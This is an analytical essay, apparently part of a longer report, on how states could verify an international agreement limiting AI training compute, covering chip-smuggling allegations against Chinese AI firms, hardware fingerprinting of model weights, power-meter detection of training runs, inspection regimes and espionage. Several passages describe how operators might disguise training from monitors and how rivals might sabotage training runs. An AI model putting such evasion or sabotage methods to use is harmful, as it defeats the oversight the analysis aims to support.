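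The official did offer one detail that others might check, saying that DeepSeek appears more than 150 times in procurement records of the Chinese military and related bodies. Reuters couldn't verify the records, which concerned DeepSeek's customers, not its chips. DeepSeek and China's foreign and commerce ministries didn't answer questions. Nvidia said its review indicated that DeepSeek "used lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100". The H800 was a slower version of the H100 that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. That September, DeepSeek said it had trained its R1 model mainly on H800s.

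Three other people told Reuters that DeepSeek did have H100s obtained after the ban, but far fewer than the 50,000 claimed by the head of a rival company. A reader of all these claims could therefore put the number of forbidden chips anywhere from none to tens of thousands.

The next claims were about Blackwell, the Nvidia chip generation after the H100's. In December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, cited unnamed sources who said that smugglers had installed Blackwell chips in data centres in countries where they were legal, waited for them to pass inspection, then dismantled them and shipped them to DeepSeek in China, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* reports that in February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told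 Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells, which were probably in its data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official expected DeepSeek to remove the technical traces that would reveal the chips, but wouldn't say how the government knew or how the company had got them.

This time Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek again said nothing. China's embassy in Washington objected to "overstretching the concept of national security", and the foreign ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, said that they weren't aware of the circumstances. Neither statement addressed whether the chips were there. The accusation included no details, so Beijing could easily respond without giving any and had no reason to say more.

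It made little difference when a named official made the claims openly. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, said that Moonshot AI had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, and had used others in Thailand. He also accused it of copying an Anthropic model through distillation, which means training one AI on another's answers. *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*, in the Straits Times, quotes him as saying that the United States had "information" about the copying. *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reported that Moonshot hadn't responded publicly and that some industry experts doubted the copying charge because the two models had come out so close together. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese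 firms of distillation in a joint public advisory. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) reported that China dismissed the advisory as smears.

The United States could still act at home. On 19 October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security announced a ban on DeepSeek's products in civilian government agencies. China's commerce ministry called the ban an abuse of national security to suppress Chinese companies, according to Global Times' *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems* (2026). The order governed which software American officials may use, so nobody had to prove anything about chips.

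The first technical evidence that outsiders could examine came in November 2026 from UnemploymentLabs, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, rather than from a government. The group studied models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are public. Before training, developers set a model's weights to random numbers. A program generates these numbers on many processor cores at once, and the resulting pattern depends on the number of cores. Nvidia's older Hopper chips, including the H100 and H800, have 132 of these cores, and Blackwell chips have 148 or 152. The researchers recreated the starting numbers for each type of chip and looked for traces of them in the finished models.

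Two DeepSeek models released in 2026 matched Blackwell chips, as did four models from other Chinese companies. The researchers checked one of the DeepSeek matches on real Blackwell chips. They also tested their method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and its results agreed with the disclosures every time, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise*. The match disappeared when they deliberately used the wrong number of cores, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*.

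This supports the official's claim in February that DeepSeek used Blackwells, but it doesn't confirm that the chips were in Inner Mongolia or that anyone smuggled them. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) reports that, according to the researchers, the findings don't establish where the chips were, how the companies got access to them or whether anybody broke export controls. The pattern directly identifies only the chips that produced the starting numbers, and the researchers infer that the same type did the training. Tom's Hardware believes that Chinese companies can currently rent such chips abroad legally.

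Under a compute agreement, the method would have two weaknesses. It works only on models whose weights are available, and a government running a secret project wouldn't publish them. Also, because the researchers have explained the method, any developer can now take care not to leave the pattern, so adaptation is a problem even when the evidence is open.

### Ways round the dilemma

Declassifying intelligence works best when the secret no longer needs protecting or the audience can check the remaining evidence itself. The FBI's full case on the Sony hack persuaded more people than its first short statement, but it came almost four years later. Evidence that late could not stop a training run that lasts a few months, though it might still justify a penalty.

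In the winter of 2021–22 the American and British governments quickly released intelligence, warning for weeks that Russia was about to invade Ukraine. Anyone could check the troop build-up in commercial satellite pictures, but no photograph showed what Vladimir Putin had decided. The French and German governments doubted the warnings almost until the invasion of 24 February 2022 proved them right. A verifier that released intelligence about a hidden data centre would have the same problem, because outsiders could check the building but not what ran inside it. Unlike the invasion, a secretly trained model might never be seen in public, so the verifier's claim might never be confirmed.

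Releasing pictures is also less persuasive than it was in 1962. Anyone can now make a convincing fake photograph with AI, and the accused state will say the pictures are fake.

A private briefing keeps the audience small and suits governments with their own intelligence agencies, which can compare what they hear with what they know. American officials briefed Russia and China about Fordow shortly before the Pittsburgh announcement, and both voted with the West in November. Governments without such agencies can only decide whether they trust the people briefing them. In an agreement between the United States and China, the most important state to persuade may be the accused one, and a private conversation with it is both a warning and an offer to settle. That may be enough for a small breach, such as a company's unregistered cluster, because a government that didn't know about the cluster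 can close it. But if the government ordered the cluster itself, it will learn from the conversation what to move.

A government can also look for open-source evidence of what it learned secretly. Once an agency knows where a site is, it can buy a commercial satellite image or ask researchers who study such images to examine the site. Once it knows the name of a front company, it can search customs data and company registers, as C4ADS did without secret help. The published evidence then doesn't depend on the secret source. This is the safest approach for a large site, but it fails for a small one, which has no distinctive features to see.

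The method can also give away the source indirectly. If a research group suddenly publishes a study of one obscure warehouse, its owner will wonder who suggested it.

Tip-offs do best in the illustration, and the nuclear cases broadly support that. Fordow went well partly because inspectors could enter the site, and Syria went badly partly because they were told too late. The main limit is that a tip-off needs someone who can receive it. Until a compute agreement creates inspectors, the United States and China can use the other three routes. The record with DeepSeek's chips suggests that they would mostly use none of them and simply assert their claims.

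### The accused state's right to answer

A state accused on secret evidence will demand to see it, with good reason. It knows its own buildings and companies better than anyone, so it is often best placed to show that the agency has made a mistake. For example, a supposed AI cluster might be a bitcoin mine, and an electricity contract could quickly prove it. Such mistakes are easier to catch when someone outside the accusing government can examine the original evidence, as IAEA staff did with the forged Niger letters.

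But the accused can also use that right to try to identify the source. A copy of a document may contain a small mark or a version number that shows which office it came from, and the wording of a question can reveal what the questioner has read.

Courts have worked on this problem in cases about individuals. In 2013 the European Union's highest court ruled in the case of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen on suspicion of financing terrorism. It said that judges must be able to see the evidence, even if it is secret, and that the accused must receive at least a summary of the reasons. If the authorities withhold evidence from the judges, the judges decide without it. In Britain, security-cleared lawyers can examine secret evidence on behalf of an accused person, but they normally can't discuss it with that person afterwards.

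A compute agreement could borrow from both. The accuser would show its evidence to a small panel of experts that both sides had approved, the panel would write a summary without the sensitive details, and the accused state would answer the summary. The panel would then give the members its opinion of the summary and the answer. This is close to Carnegie and Carson's vault with a right of reply added, and like the vault, it might not stop a state skilled at hacking from reading everything. States have also been much less willing than individuals to accept judgement on evidence they haven't seen. Iran answered questions about the documents for years and never accepted that the process was fair.

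Concealing that a tip existed is worse for the accused. In 2013 Reuters reported that the US Drug Enforcement Administration had trained its agents to hide leads that came from intercepts by recreating the investigation from another starting point, such as a traffic stop. Defence lawyers objected that they couldn't challenge evidence they didn't know about. An agency does something similar when it gives a finding to a research group and lets the group present it as its own discovery. If the arrangement became known, other states would trust the group's next finding less.

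Accused parties also have secrets to protect. Carnegie and Carson describe a trade dispute in which the European Union accused South Korea of unfairly subsidising its shipbuilders. South Korea refused to hand over the shipbuilders' costs because competitors could use them, and outsiders couldn't tell whether it was protecting business secrets or hiding its guilt. An AI company accused of a forbidden training run would be in much the same position. Its logs might clear it, but they would also show how it trains its models, which its rivals would want to know, so it might refuse to share them even if it were innocent.

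## What can inspectors establish that intelligence cannot, and the reverse?

Inspection rights are the access to sites, records and staff that a party has agreed to give. A company that won't hand over its training logs may still let inspectors count its chips. Inspectors can handle the machines, take readings and question staff, which satellites cannot do. But they can only visit sites that somebody already knows about, and only if the host lets them in.

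### Inside a data centre

Inspectors would probably start by counting chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking each chip's unique identifier against a register of owners and locations. If a party declared 10,000 H100s in 1,250 servers, and a team of two needed five minutes to check a server, one team would need about 104 hours. Six teams could finish in two or three working days.

Checking a random sample of servers would be quicker than checking them all. If 5% of the declared servers are missing or swapped, a sample of 60 will include at least one of them about 95% of the time, and one team can check 60 in five hours. But a sample drawn from the party's own list can't reveal extra servers that aren't on it. Inspectors would also have to pick racks on the floor and check that they are on the list, as auditors do in a warehouse.

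A chip count can be out of date as soon as the inspectors leave, so Scher and Thiergart propose cameras on the chips and joint monitoring of everything that goes in or out. Such monitoring has a precedent from 1988, when American inspectors began watching the gates of a Soviet missile factory and Soviet inspectors began watching those of one in Utah.

Power readings offer a check on the count. The 1,250 servers should draw at most about 13 megawatts, not counting cooling. If a meter on their supply reads 16, the extra 3 megawatts could be running some 2,300 undeclared H100s. A reading of 13 doesn't rule out undeclared chips, because the declared ones may be partly idle while others use the remaining power. Scher and Thiergart add that the comparison is difficult where a building mixes old and new chips, or AI chips and ordinary ones.

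Inspectors could also check how the chips are wired together. Chips that train a model together exchange a lot of data, while chips that answer users' questions send out only short pieces of text. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a site into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones leading out. Inspectors would need physical access to check the cables but wouldn't have to see any code.

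Records reveal more but are easier to fake. If a register lists only the size and purpose of each job, an operator could split one forbidden run into several innocent-looking entries. A full training transcript, with the data, the settings and saved copies of the unfinished model, is much harder to fake because a verifier can repeat parts of the training. But it contains nearly everything a rival would want to steal.

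Interviews cost little and could start at once. Inspectors can compare what staff remember with the logs. For example, a technician might remember replacing forty failed servers in May when the log mentions six. Baker and colleagues say the value of interviews depends on how well accomplices can lie, which nobody knows in advance.

The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would make such checks permanent. Inspectors and instruments would monitor declared clusters continuously. If this monitoring couldn't give enough assurance that the chips were being used within the rules, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. The draft compares this arrangement to American slaughterhouses, which can't operate unless government meat inspectors are present.

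Inspectors who examine one building can't learn from it whether the same company has another cluster abroad, or what a minister said about the project in private. An intelligence agency with a good source may know both and still not know how many chips are in the racks.

### What a power meter could add

Inspectors might be able to recognize training by its regular pattern of power use. Thousands of chips process a batch of data at high power, then exchange results at lower power, and repeat this cycle about once a second. When a model is answering users (inference), requests start and finish at irregular times, so power use has no steady cycle.

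Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether readings from a meter on a site's power supply could be used to distinguish training from inference. They simulated the power use of a data centre in which one job took 90% of the AI load and small training jobs took the rest. The main job was either training or the inference the operator had declared. Their program searched each five-minute recording for a repeating pattern in power use and tracked it as it sped up or slowed down, a technique borrowed from sonar and the search for gravitational waves.

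When the operator wasn't trying to hide training runs, the program recognised at least 96% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the honest recordings. A simpler test that looked for a beat at one fixed speed caught 98% of runs when the beat was perfectly steady, but only 23% when its speed varied moderately.

The meter can be simple, but it has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. The billing records that an agency might steal from a power company usually give a total for every 15 minutes or every hour, so they would be useless for this, and someone has to be allowed to fit the meter.

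If each five-minute recording had a 1% false-alarm rate, an honest site would set off about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 recordings. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined each day's recordings and aimed for a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per site. They got three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without the main training run. At that rate, 1,000 sites would still produce one or two false alarms a day, so inspectors would need a way to follow up.

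They also tried eight ways an operator could disguise the rhythm. The program still caught nearly everything unless the operator made the amount of work in each cycle vary wildly. The most effective version escaped notice in 73% of the five-minute recordings, but the day-long test caught 87% of those runs. In a small experiment, the operator also needed 93% more computing to train an equally good model this way.

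These results are promising, but no one has tried the method on a real data centre. The simulated training follows published measurements, but the researchers designed the simulated inference themselves and haven't checked it against real recordings. They measured the overhead of hiding on a model with 30 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model. Equipment that smooths the load before it reaches the meter could remove the beat entirely, and an operator might install it legitimately, to protect the grid. Inspectors could respond by moving the meter closer to the chips.

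The meter detects a regular cycle, which doesn't always come from training. Some large batches of inference work and the power controls on some chips produce a similar one. Legal small training runs would also set off the alarm, and Kimpson and colleagues' method can't measure a run's size, so an alarm is a reason to check the records.

### Four ways to ask for access

Access to declared sites is easier because the party has already agreed to it. For suspected sites, negotiators of past agreements wrote quite different rules.

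| | Notice | Who has to agree | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA special inspection | No fixed period, but the state must consult at once | The state. If it refuses, the IAEA's board can call the access essential and urgent | The IAEA must consider the information it has inadequate |
| IAEA complementary access | 24 hours, or two hours if inspectors are already on the site | No vote | The IAEA gives its reasons, and usually lets the state explain an inconsistency beforehand |
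| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | At least 12 hours before the team reaches the country | Goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41-member council object within 12 hours | The accuser must supply all the appropriate information behind its concern |
| Nuclear test ban on-site inspection | At least 24 hours before the team reaches the country | At least 30 of 51 council members must approve, within 96 hours of the request | Data from the treaty's monitoring stations, or technical information from national technical means |

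Complementary access comes from the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA introduced in 1997 after its failure in Iraq, and applies only in states that have accepted the protocol. It's the fastest and least dramatic of the four. Inspectors can go to many places besides those with nuclear material, and can ask to take environmental samples at a location the state never declared. If the state can't let them in, it may offer samples from nearby instead.

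The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the accuser the strongest position. Any member can demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory, and the accused has no right to refuse. The council can stop the inspection only if 31 of its members vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Once the team lands, the host can take up to 108 hours to let it inside, so inspectors may not get in until five days after the first notice. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival, the host must start recording the vehicles that leave the site.

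Five days is a long time when the evidence can be moved by lorry. The 1,250 servers in the earlier example weigh about 160 tonnes, or eight lorry loads.

There is no public record of any member requesting a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, although the United States has formally accused several members of breaking it. The reasons are probably political. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish, and the accused can request an inspection in return. Members also have less confrontational options, such as asking another member for an explanation, which is due within ten days.

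The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, allows an inspection only if 30 members approve it. The draft had required a simple majority, but negotiators raised the number after China objected. A state that makes a frivolous request may have to pay for the inspection or lose the right to request another. The treaty isn't in force because several states whose ratification it needs, including the United States and China, haven't ratified it. Open Nuclear Network (2024) notes that inspectors have practised the procedure, but the rules for first asking a suspected state to explain itself have received far less attention.

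This treaty also has the clearest rule on intelligence. *Article IV*, an analysis on the Federation of American Scientists' website, recounts that some states wanted to keep national technical means out of inspection requests because the few countries with good satellites might use them selectively. They lost, but the treaty limits the evidence to technical information obtained in line with international law. When China signed, it declared that it firmly opposed the use of espionage or human intelligence to infringe its sovereignty.

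If an AI agreement copied the test ban's rule, its inspectors could follow up a satellite photograph but probably not a technician's report. That would help them find 100-megawatt data centres but would be nearly useless for finding a cluster of 1,000 chips, because the building housing it would look ordinary from above.

### North Korea, 1992–93: the inspectors had the evidence but not the access

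North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but the agreement that opened all its nuclear material to IAEA inspection took effect only in April 1992. Until then, the agency's safeguards covered only a small research reactor and one other installation. North Korea then told the agency that it had extracted less than 100 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel in a single operation in 1990.

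Inspectors took samples and found that North Korea's declaration couldn't be right. In a briefing to the Security Council published by the IAEA (1993), its director general, Hans Blix, compared the declared plutonium and waste to two gloves that didn't match. There had to be more of both somewhere, and the analysis suggested several reprocessing operations. North Korea had agreed to the sampling voluntarily. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of conversations among IAEA veterans, one of them recalls that the North Koreans didn't know how powerful the new sampling technique was.

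American satellite images then showed the inspectors where the missing waste might be. Two IAEA officials had visited one of the suspected buildings in September 1992 and seen a single storey containing military equipment. Pictures taken during its construction showed a lower storey, which landscaping had since buried. At another site, images from that autumn showed workers covering what looked like a waste store with earth, removing the road and planting trees. The officials had visited a third site and ruled it out, convinced that it had nothing to do with nuclear work.

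The visit had misled the inspectors about the building, and they couldn't tell from the pictures alone how much plutonium there was. Blix explained that a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but making each kilogram produces about 200 cubic metres of waste. If inspectors could sample the waste, they could work out the amount of plutonium.

The IAEA asked informally for a visit in late 1992 and got no clear answer. It formally requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993, the first time it had tried to use that power at an undeclared site. North Korea said both places were military. The IAEA's board looked at the satellite pictures in a closed session and on 25 February called on North Korea, without a vote, to let the inspectors in. On 12 March North Korea announced it was leaving the treaty, and on 1 April the board declared it in breach of its obligations.

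Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, an extract from a history of the agency, considers the images a useful precedent for giving inspectors national intelligence. They convinced a board of governments, which hadn't happened before. But Fischer also calls the special inspection procedure "very confrontational". The Security Council only invited North Korea to comply. The 1994 deal that ended the crisis froze North Korea's plutonium programme and postponed any visit to the two sites for at least five years. It collapsed before inspectors reached them, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

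The refusal was a breach that the IAEA could prove without revealing anything about the satellites, but it didn't settle the original question of how much plutonium North Korea had.

### Kumchang-ri, 1998–99: access, and an empty tunnel

Five years later American intelligence agencies became worried about a huge excavation near the village of Kumchang-ri, about 40 kilometres north-west of North Korea's main nuclear centre. FAS's *Kumchangni* lists features that made the site look nuclear, including a large military guard, a high-voltage line, dams and enough underground space for a big reactor. In October 1998 a South Korean opposition politician claimed that the site would eventually yield enough plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year.

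The suspicion had become public that August. American envoys went to Pyongyang in November but did not get acceptable access, the Los Angeles Times reported in *N. Korea Bars U.S. Access to Suspected Nuclear Site*. North Korea denied that the site was nuclear and reportedly wanted $300 million to let anyone see it.

The United States and North Korea reached a deal on 16 March 1999, after four rounds of talks. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection*, the United States promised a project to improve North Korean potato growing, and insisted that it wasn't paying for access and that food aid was a separate humanitarian matter. But North Korea received 600,000 tons of food, worth about $300 million, after the inspection, according to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*.

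Fourteen Americans spent three days at the site in May. They measured and filmed every tunnel, going back and forth at their own pace. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) reproduces the official report, in which the team said it had seen bare rock, no sign that anyone had ever installed equipment, and no attempt to conceal anything. The United States concluded that the site held no reactor or plutonium plant and was the wrong shape for a reactor. A team returned a year later and found that nothing had changed.

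In three days at Kumchang-ri, the visitors established that North Korea hadn't broken its promises there, which intelligence analysts hadn't been able to determine in nine months. The visitors couldn't establish what the tunnels were for, so their finding didn't prove the site innocent. At a briefing at the time, the U.S. State Department acknowledged that construction hadn't reached the stage when relevant equipment would be expected. According to the final report, a nuclear plant might fit there after substantial modifications.

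The false alarm had also led members of Congress to threaten to stop paying for the fuel oil that the United States owed North Korea under the 1994 deal, which would have endangered a working freeze on plutonium production. An empty data hall would be as hard to interpret as the tunnels, because the inspectors might have come too early, too late or to the wrong place.

### Does a refusal mean guilt?

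North Korea resisted access in both 1993 and 1998, and its officials said each time that the site had a military or security purpose. It almost certainly had something to hide in 1993, but the 1998 site was an empty tunnel.

Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal of inspection as a breach in itself, and perhaps presuming that the refusing party has committed a more serious one. The presumption is reasonable only if innocent parties rarely refuse. In the earlier example, a site flagged by two independent tests had a 24% chance of being a violation. If guilty states refuse 60% of the time and innocent ones 10%, a refusal raises that probability to 65%. If innocent states instead refuse 40% of the time, it rises to only 32%.

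Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why innocent states might refuse inspections quite often. Inspectors who can see whether a country is cheating can usually see other things too, such as how well it has defended a base. An agreement has to give inspectors enough access to detect cheating, but not so much that their side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions.

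Coe and Vaynman's leading example is Iraq. They argue that after 1996 Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors mainly to protect himself. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and American spies had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors wanted to search the palaces where he lived, and the office that had hidden his weapons also ran his bodyguards. The US government took the obstruction as a sign that he still had weapons. Their account contradicts the explanation, mentioned earlier, that he wanted to keep Iran unsure whether he had weapons. Relying here on the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, they say there is no evidence for that explanation.

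They put the argument into a mathematical model. Leaving out a small discount for delay, a state will keep its promise if:

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a round of secret cheating succeeds, and *τ* is the chance that the other side notices an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is what the cheat loses if the deal collapses, *G* is what it gains if the cheating works, and *k* is what cheating costs. The left side contains *λ* because, in the model, everybody finds out once a weapon is finished.

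Suppose *S* is 20, *G* is 60 and *k* is 1 (invented numbers). If cheating has a 10% chance of success per round, the monitoring side needs only a 17% chance of noticing it, but if the chance of success is 30%, the monitoring side needs a 79% chance. This is a problem for compute agreements because a training run can finish in weeks. A finished model may also stay secret, unlike most finished weapons. If only monitoring can expose the cheating, the required chances rise to 25% and 85%.

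Intelligence alone can sometimes verify an agreement well enough that inspectors aren't needed. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could hardly miss a ship that took years to build in the open. They never agreed limits on aircraft or armies, which would have needed inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how weak its forces were. By the same reasoning, intelligence might be enough to verify a limit that only a 100-megawatt data centre could break, while a limit of 10^24 operations would need inspectors nearly everywhere.

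*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how Soviet objections to on-site inspection blocked Cold War agreements until the early 1970s, when both sides settled for satellites and other national means of verification. It proposes trial inspections of data centres as a step towards an international agency. Trials would let governments learn how much an inspector sees, which they can now only guess.

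Coe and Vaynman's theory fits their cases well, but they chose the cases. Governments also have other reasons to dislike inspectors, including pride, bureaucratic habit and domestic politics. Soviet leaders eventually decided that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence.

### Checking without seeing

The trade-off between access and secrecy gets easier if inspectors can learn only the answer to their question. When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles, American negotiators first demanded "anytime anywhere" inspections, but dropped this after US officials realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American factories. The 1987 treaty relied partly on a sensor at the factory gate that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones.

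The power meter is the nearest thing to that sensor for AI, since it records the total load and nothing about the model. Scher and Thiergart describe others that would reveal a little more. The computer that repeats samples of a training run could sit in a small data centre that both sides trusted and report only whether the results matched. Some Nvidia chips can also run programs in a sealed part of the hardware, where an evaluator could test a model without being able to copy it.

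These methods would help most at declared sites, where an AI company could use them to prove what it did without handing over its logs. But they aren't ready. Scher and Thiergart think a determined state may be able to extract secrets from today's chips, and they call a computing facility that both rivals trust "a tall order".

Suspected sites are harder to inspect because letting inspectors in can reveal unrelated secrets. If the building is on a military base, for example, they will see parts of the base on the way in. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this through "managed access", which lets the host remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, offer a random selection of rooms and log off its computers. Logging off computers makes sense when inspectors are looking for nerve agent, but in a data centre the computers are the evidence, so an AI agreement would need a different rule.

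### Putting the two together

| | Intelligence | Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Potentially anywhere, but patchy | Thorough at declared sites; elsewhere only if the rules and the host allow it |
| Consent | None needed | Needed when signing, and in practice again at the gate |
| Speed | Agencies can start now, but a particular answer may take years | Hours to about a week under existing treaties; nine months at Kumchang-ri |
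| Proof that others can use | Weak, unless the agency can reveal its source | Strong, because both sides can examine the same count or reading |
| Secrets exposed | The agency's sources and methods | The host's technology, bases and business |
| Cost of a false alarm | Some analysts' time, if the suspicion stays private | Public embarrassment, and sometimes concessions or damage to the agreement |

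Inspectors and intelligence agencies mostly have different weaknesses, which is the argument for combining them. In the earlier example of 1,000 sites with one violator, if an agency referred every site that failed a single test, inspectors would have to visit about 51 sites, and no government would accept 50 searches of innocent sites. If the agency referred only sites that failed two independent tests, inspectors would visit about three and would reach the violator 81% of the time. The innocent owners they visited would have a chance to clear themselves within a few days.

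The agency also has to protect its source. Inspectors could help by visiting several places for each tip-off, so that the owner of the hidden cluster can't be sure anyone informed on it. This would need an agreement that allows some visits without a stated suspicion, as the IAEA's agreements do at declared sites. The challenge procedures don't allow this, because the accuser has to explain its suspicion.

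After passing on a tip, the agency should keep watching the site. Once the host knows that inspectors are coming, it has hours or days to act, and a satellite or a nearby source may be most useful then. The pictures of workers planting trees over a North Korean waste store were better evidence than the undisturbed store had been. If lorries left a suspected data centre the night after the inspection request, the agency could try to follow them, and the inspectors could ask to see wherever they stopped.

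## Could spying undermine the agreement it is meant to check?

A satellite picture of a data centre does its owner little harm. An agency that breaks into the building's computers could count the jobs running on the chips, but it could also copy an AI model or turn off the cooling. Governments can't check a compute agreement without intelligence, so negotiators would have to decide which kinds of spying to tolerate.

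### What arms treaties protect

In the early 1960s the Soviet Union argued at the United Nations that satellite reconnaissance was illegal espionage, but it dropped the argument once it had good satellites of its own. The arms control analyst Michael Krepon writes that the first arms control agreements to protect monitoring satellites were the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and its companion, the SALT I agreement on missile numbers.

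Under Article XII of the ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to check each other's compliance with national technical means, used "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". They also promised not to interfere with each other's means or defeat them by deliberate concealment. SALT I had the same clause, with a proviso that neither side had to change existing construction practices, so a shipyard that already built under a roof could continue to do so.

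Later treaties repeated these promises, and START I (1991) also required each side to share nearly all the data its missiles transmitted during test flights, along with any equipment the other side needed to read it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which isn't in force, has a weaker version of the promises. According to FAS, a party may not destroy, blind or jam another party's satellites, ships, aircraft or ground stations, but it may still protect sensitive sites that have nothing to do with the treaty. In an AI agreement, that exception could make the rule ineffective, because any army could claim its data centre was unrelated and outsiders couldn't check the claim from overhead images.

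In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) searched a database of 33 treaties and found ten bans on interference and seven on concealment, all in treaties between two parties. The count looks slightly too low, since the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe also protected its many members' technical means of verification. But such bans are rare outside treaties between the superpowers, and no treaty in force has ever bound the United States and China to one. The Aerospace Corporation warned in *Noninterference with National Technical Means* that the formal bans would lapse with New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, which expired in February 2026.

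### Why agents and hackers get no protection

The treaties don't list what counts as a national technical means, but their wording suggests that agents and hackers don't qualify. An agent isn't a technical device. The Federation of American Scientists describes the means as ways of sensing a treaty partner "from a distance", and a satellite does this from space, which no state owns. An agent works on the other state's territory and breaks its laws, and a hacker breaks into computers there. Treating hacking as a protected means would also be impractical, because a company that fixed a hole in its software would be interfering with verification.

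This doesn't make spying illegal under international law. According to *International Law and Intelligence Collection* (2011), legality depends on where and how the spying happens. *The Legality of Espionage in Peacetime* (Najem and Aljahani, 2025) also found the law ambiguous, especially for hacking. Despite the ambiguity, most governments spy on others and arrest the spies they catch.

The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would change this for some human sources. Its whistleblower rules protect anyone who in good faith gives "the coalition or a Party" credible information about a violation, and they bar prosecution as well as dismissal. On paper, a Chinese engineer could tell the American embassy about a hidden cluster without being prosecuted at home, though an agent who also sold missile plans could still be. The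 draft leaves out rewards, noting that they might look like paying citizens to betray their countries, and many governments would probably see the legal immunity the same way.

A workable agreement might draw the lines like this:

| Activity | Older arms treaties | Possible rule in an AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites, and sensors outside the other side's territory | Protected | Protected |
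| An insider reporting a violation | Not mentioned | Safe from punishment |
| Recruiting agents | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, so the host may arrest them |
| Hacking to read records | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, or limited to certain systems |
| Hacking to copy a model or disable a site | Not mentioned | Banned |

### One break-in, several uses

The last two rows are hard to keep apart, because an intruder who can read a system can often change it.

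| Where the intruder gets in | What it reveals about compliance | What else the intruder could do |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier's order records | How many servers went where | Steal commercial secrets |
| Cooling and power controls | How hard the site is working | Overheat the chips or shut them down |
| The program that schedules jobs | Which jobs ran, and on how many chips | Cancel or corrupt a training run |
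| Storage for trained models | What the developer has built | Steal or damage the model |

The amount of data an intruder takes can be a clue to their purpose. A month of job records might fill a few megabytes, while a model made of a trillion one-byte numbers fills a terabyte, hundreds of thousands of times as much. A company that logs its outgoing traffic could therefore notice a theft, or reassure itself that none took place. Traffic logs would help much less in detecting sabotage, because a command to stop the chillers is tiny.

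Victims also infer an intruder's intentions from its choice of target. In February 2024 American agencies said that a Chinese state hacking group, Volt Typhoon, had entered the networks of energy, water and transport companies. They concluded that it was preparing for sabotage, partly because those networks held little worth spying on. China denied involvement. The owner of an AI data centre couldn't infer intent this way, because an intruder could have good reason to monitor the site, steal from it or disable it.

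Physical access has the same problem. Shah and Feldman (2026) point out in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that American and Chinese companies increasingly rent space in the same buildings, especially in Southeast Asia. A technician with regular access could plant a listening device or swap a component. The technician could also count a neighbour's servers, which is what a verifier wants, but no security officer would assume that counting was the only purpose.

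### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) based a proposal on this mixture of watching and threatening. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's project before letting that rival gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. Because each side knows this, neither should try. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

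Their ladder of responses starts with espionage against a developer's messages, devices and buildings. Next come stealing the model and secretly spoiling training runs, for instance by making chips fail more often. Above those are open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, then missiles, and finally wider hostilities. They also note that training runs are unpredictable even without sabotage, so a victim may blame the damage on bad luck. But once governments know that rivals sabotage training runs, they may also mistake an ordinary bug for an attack.

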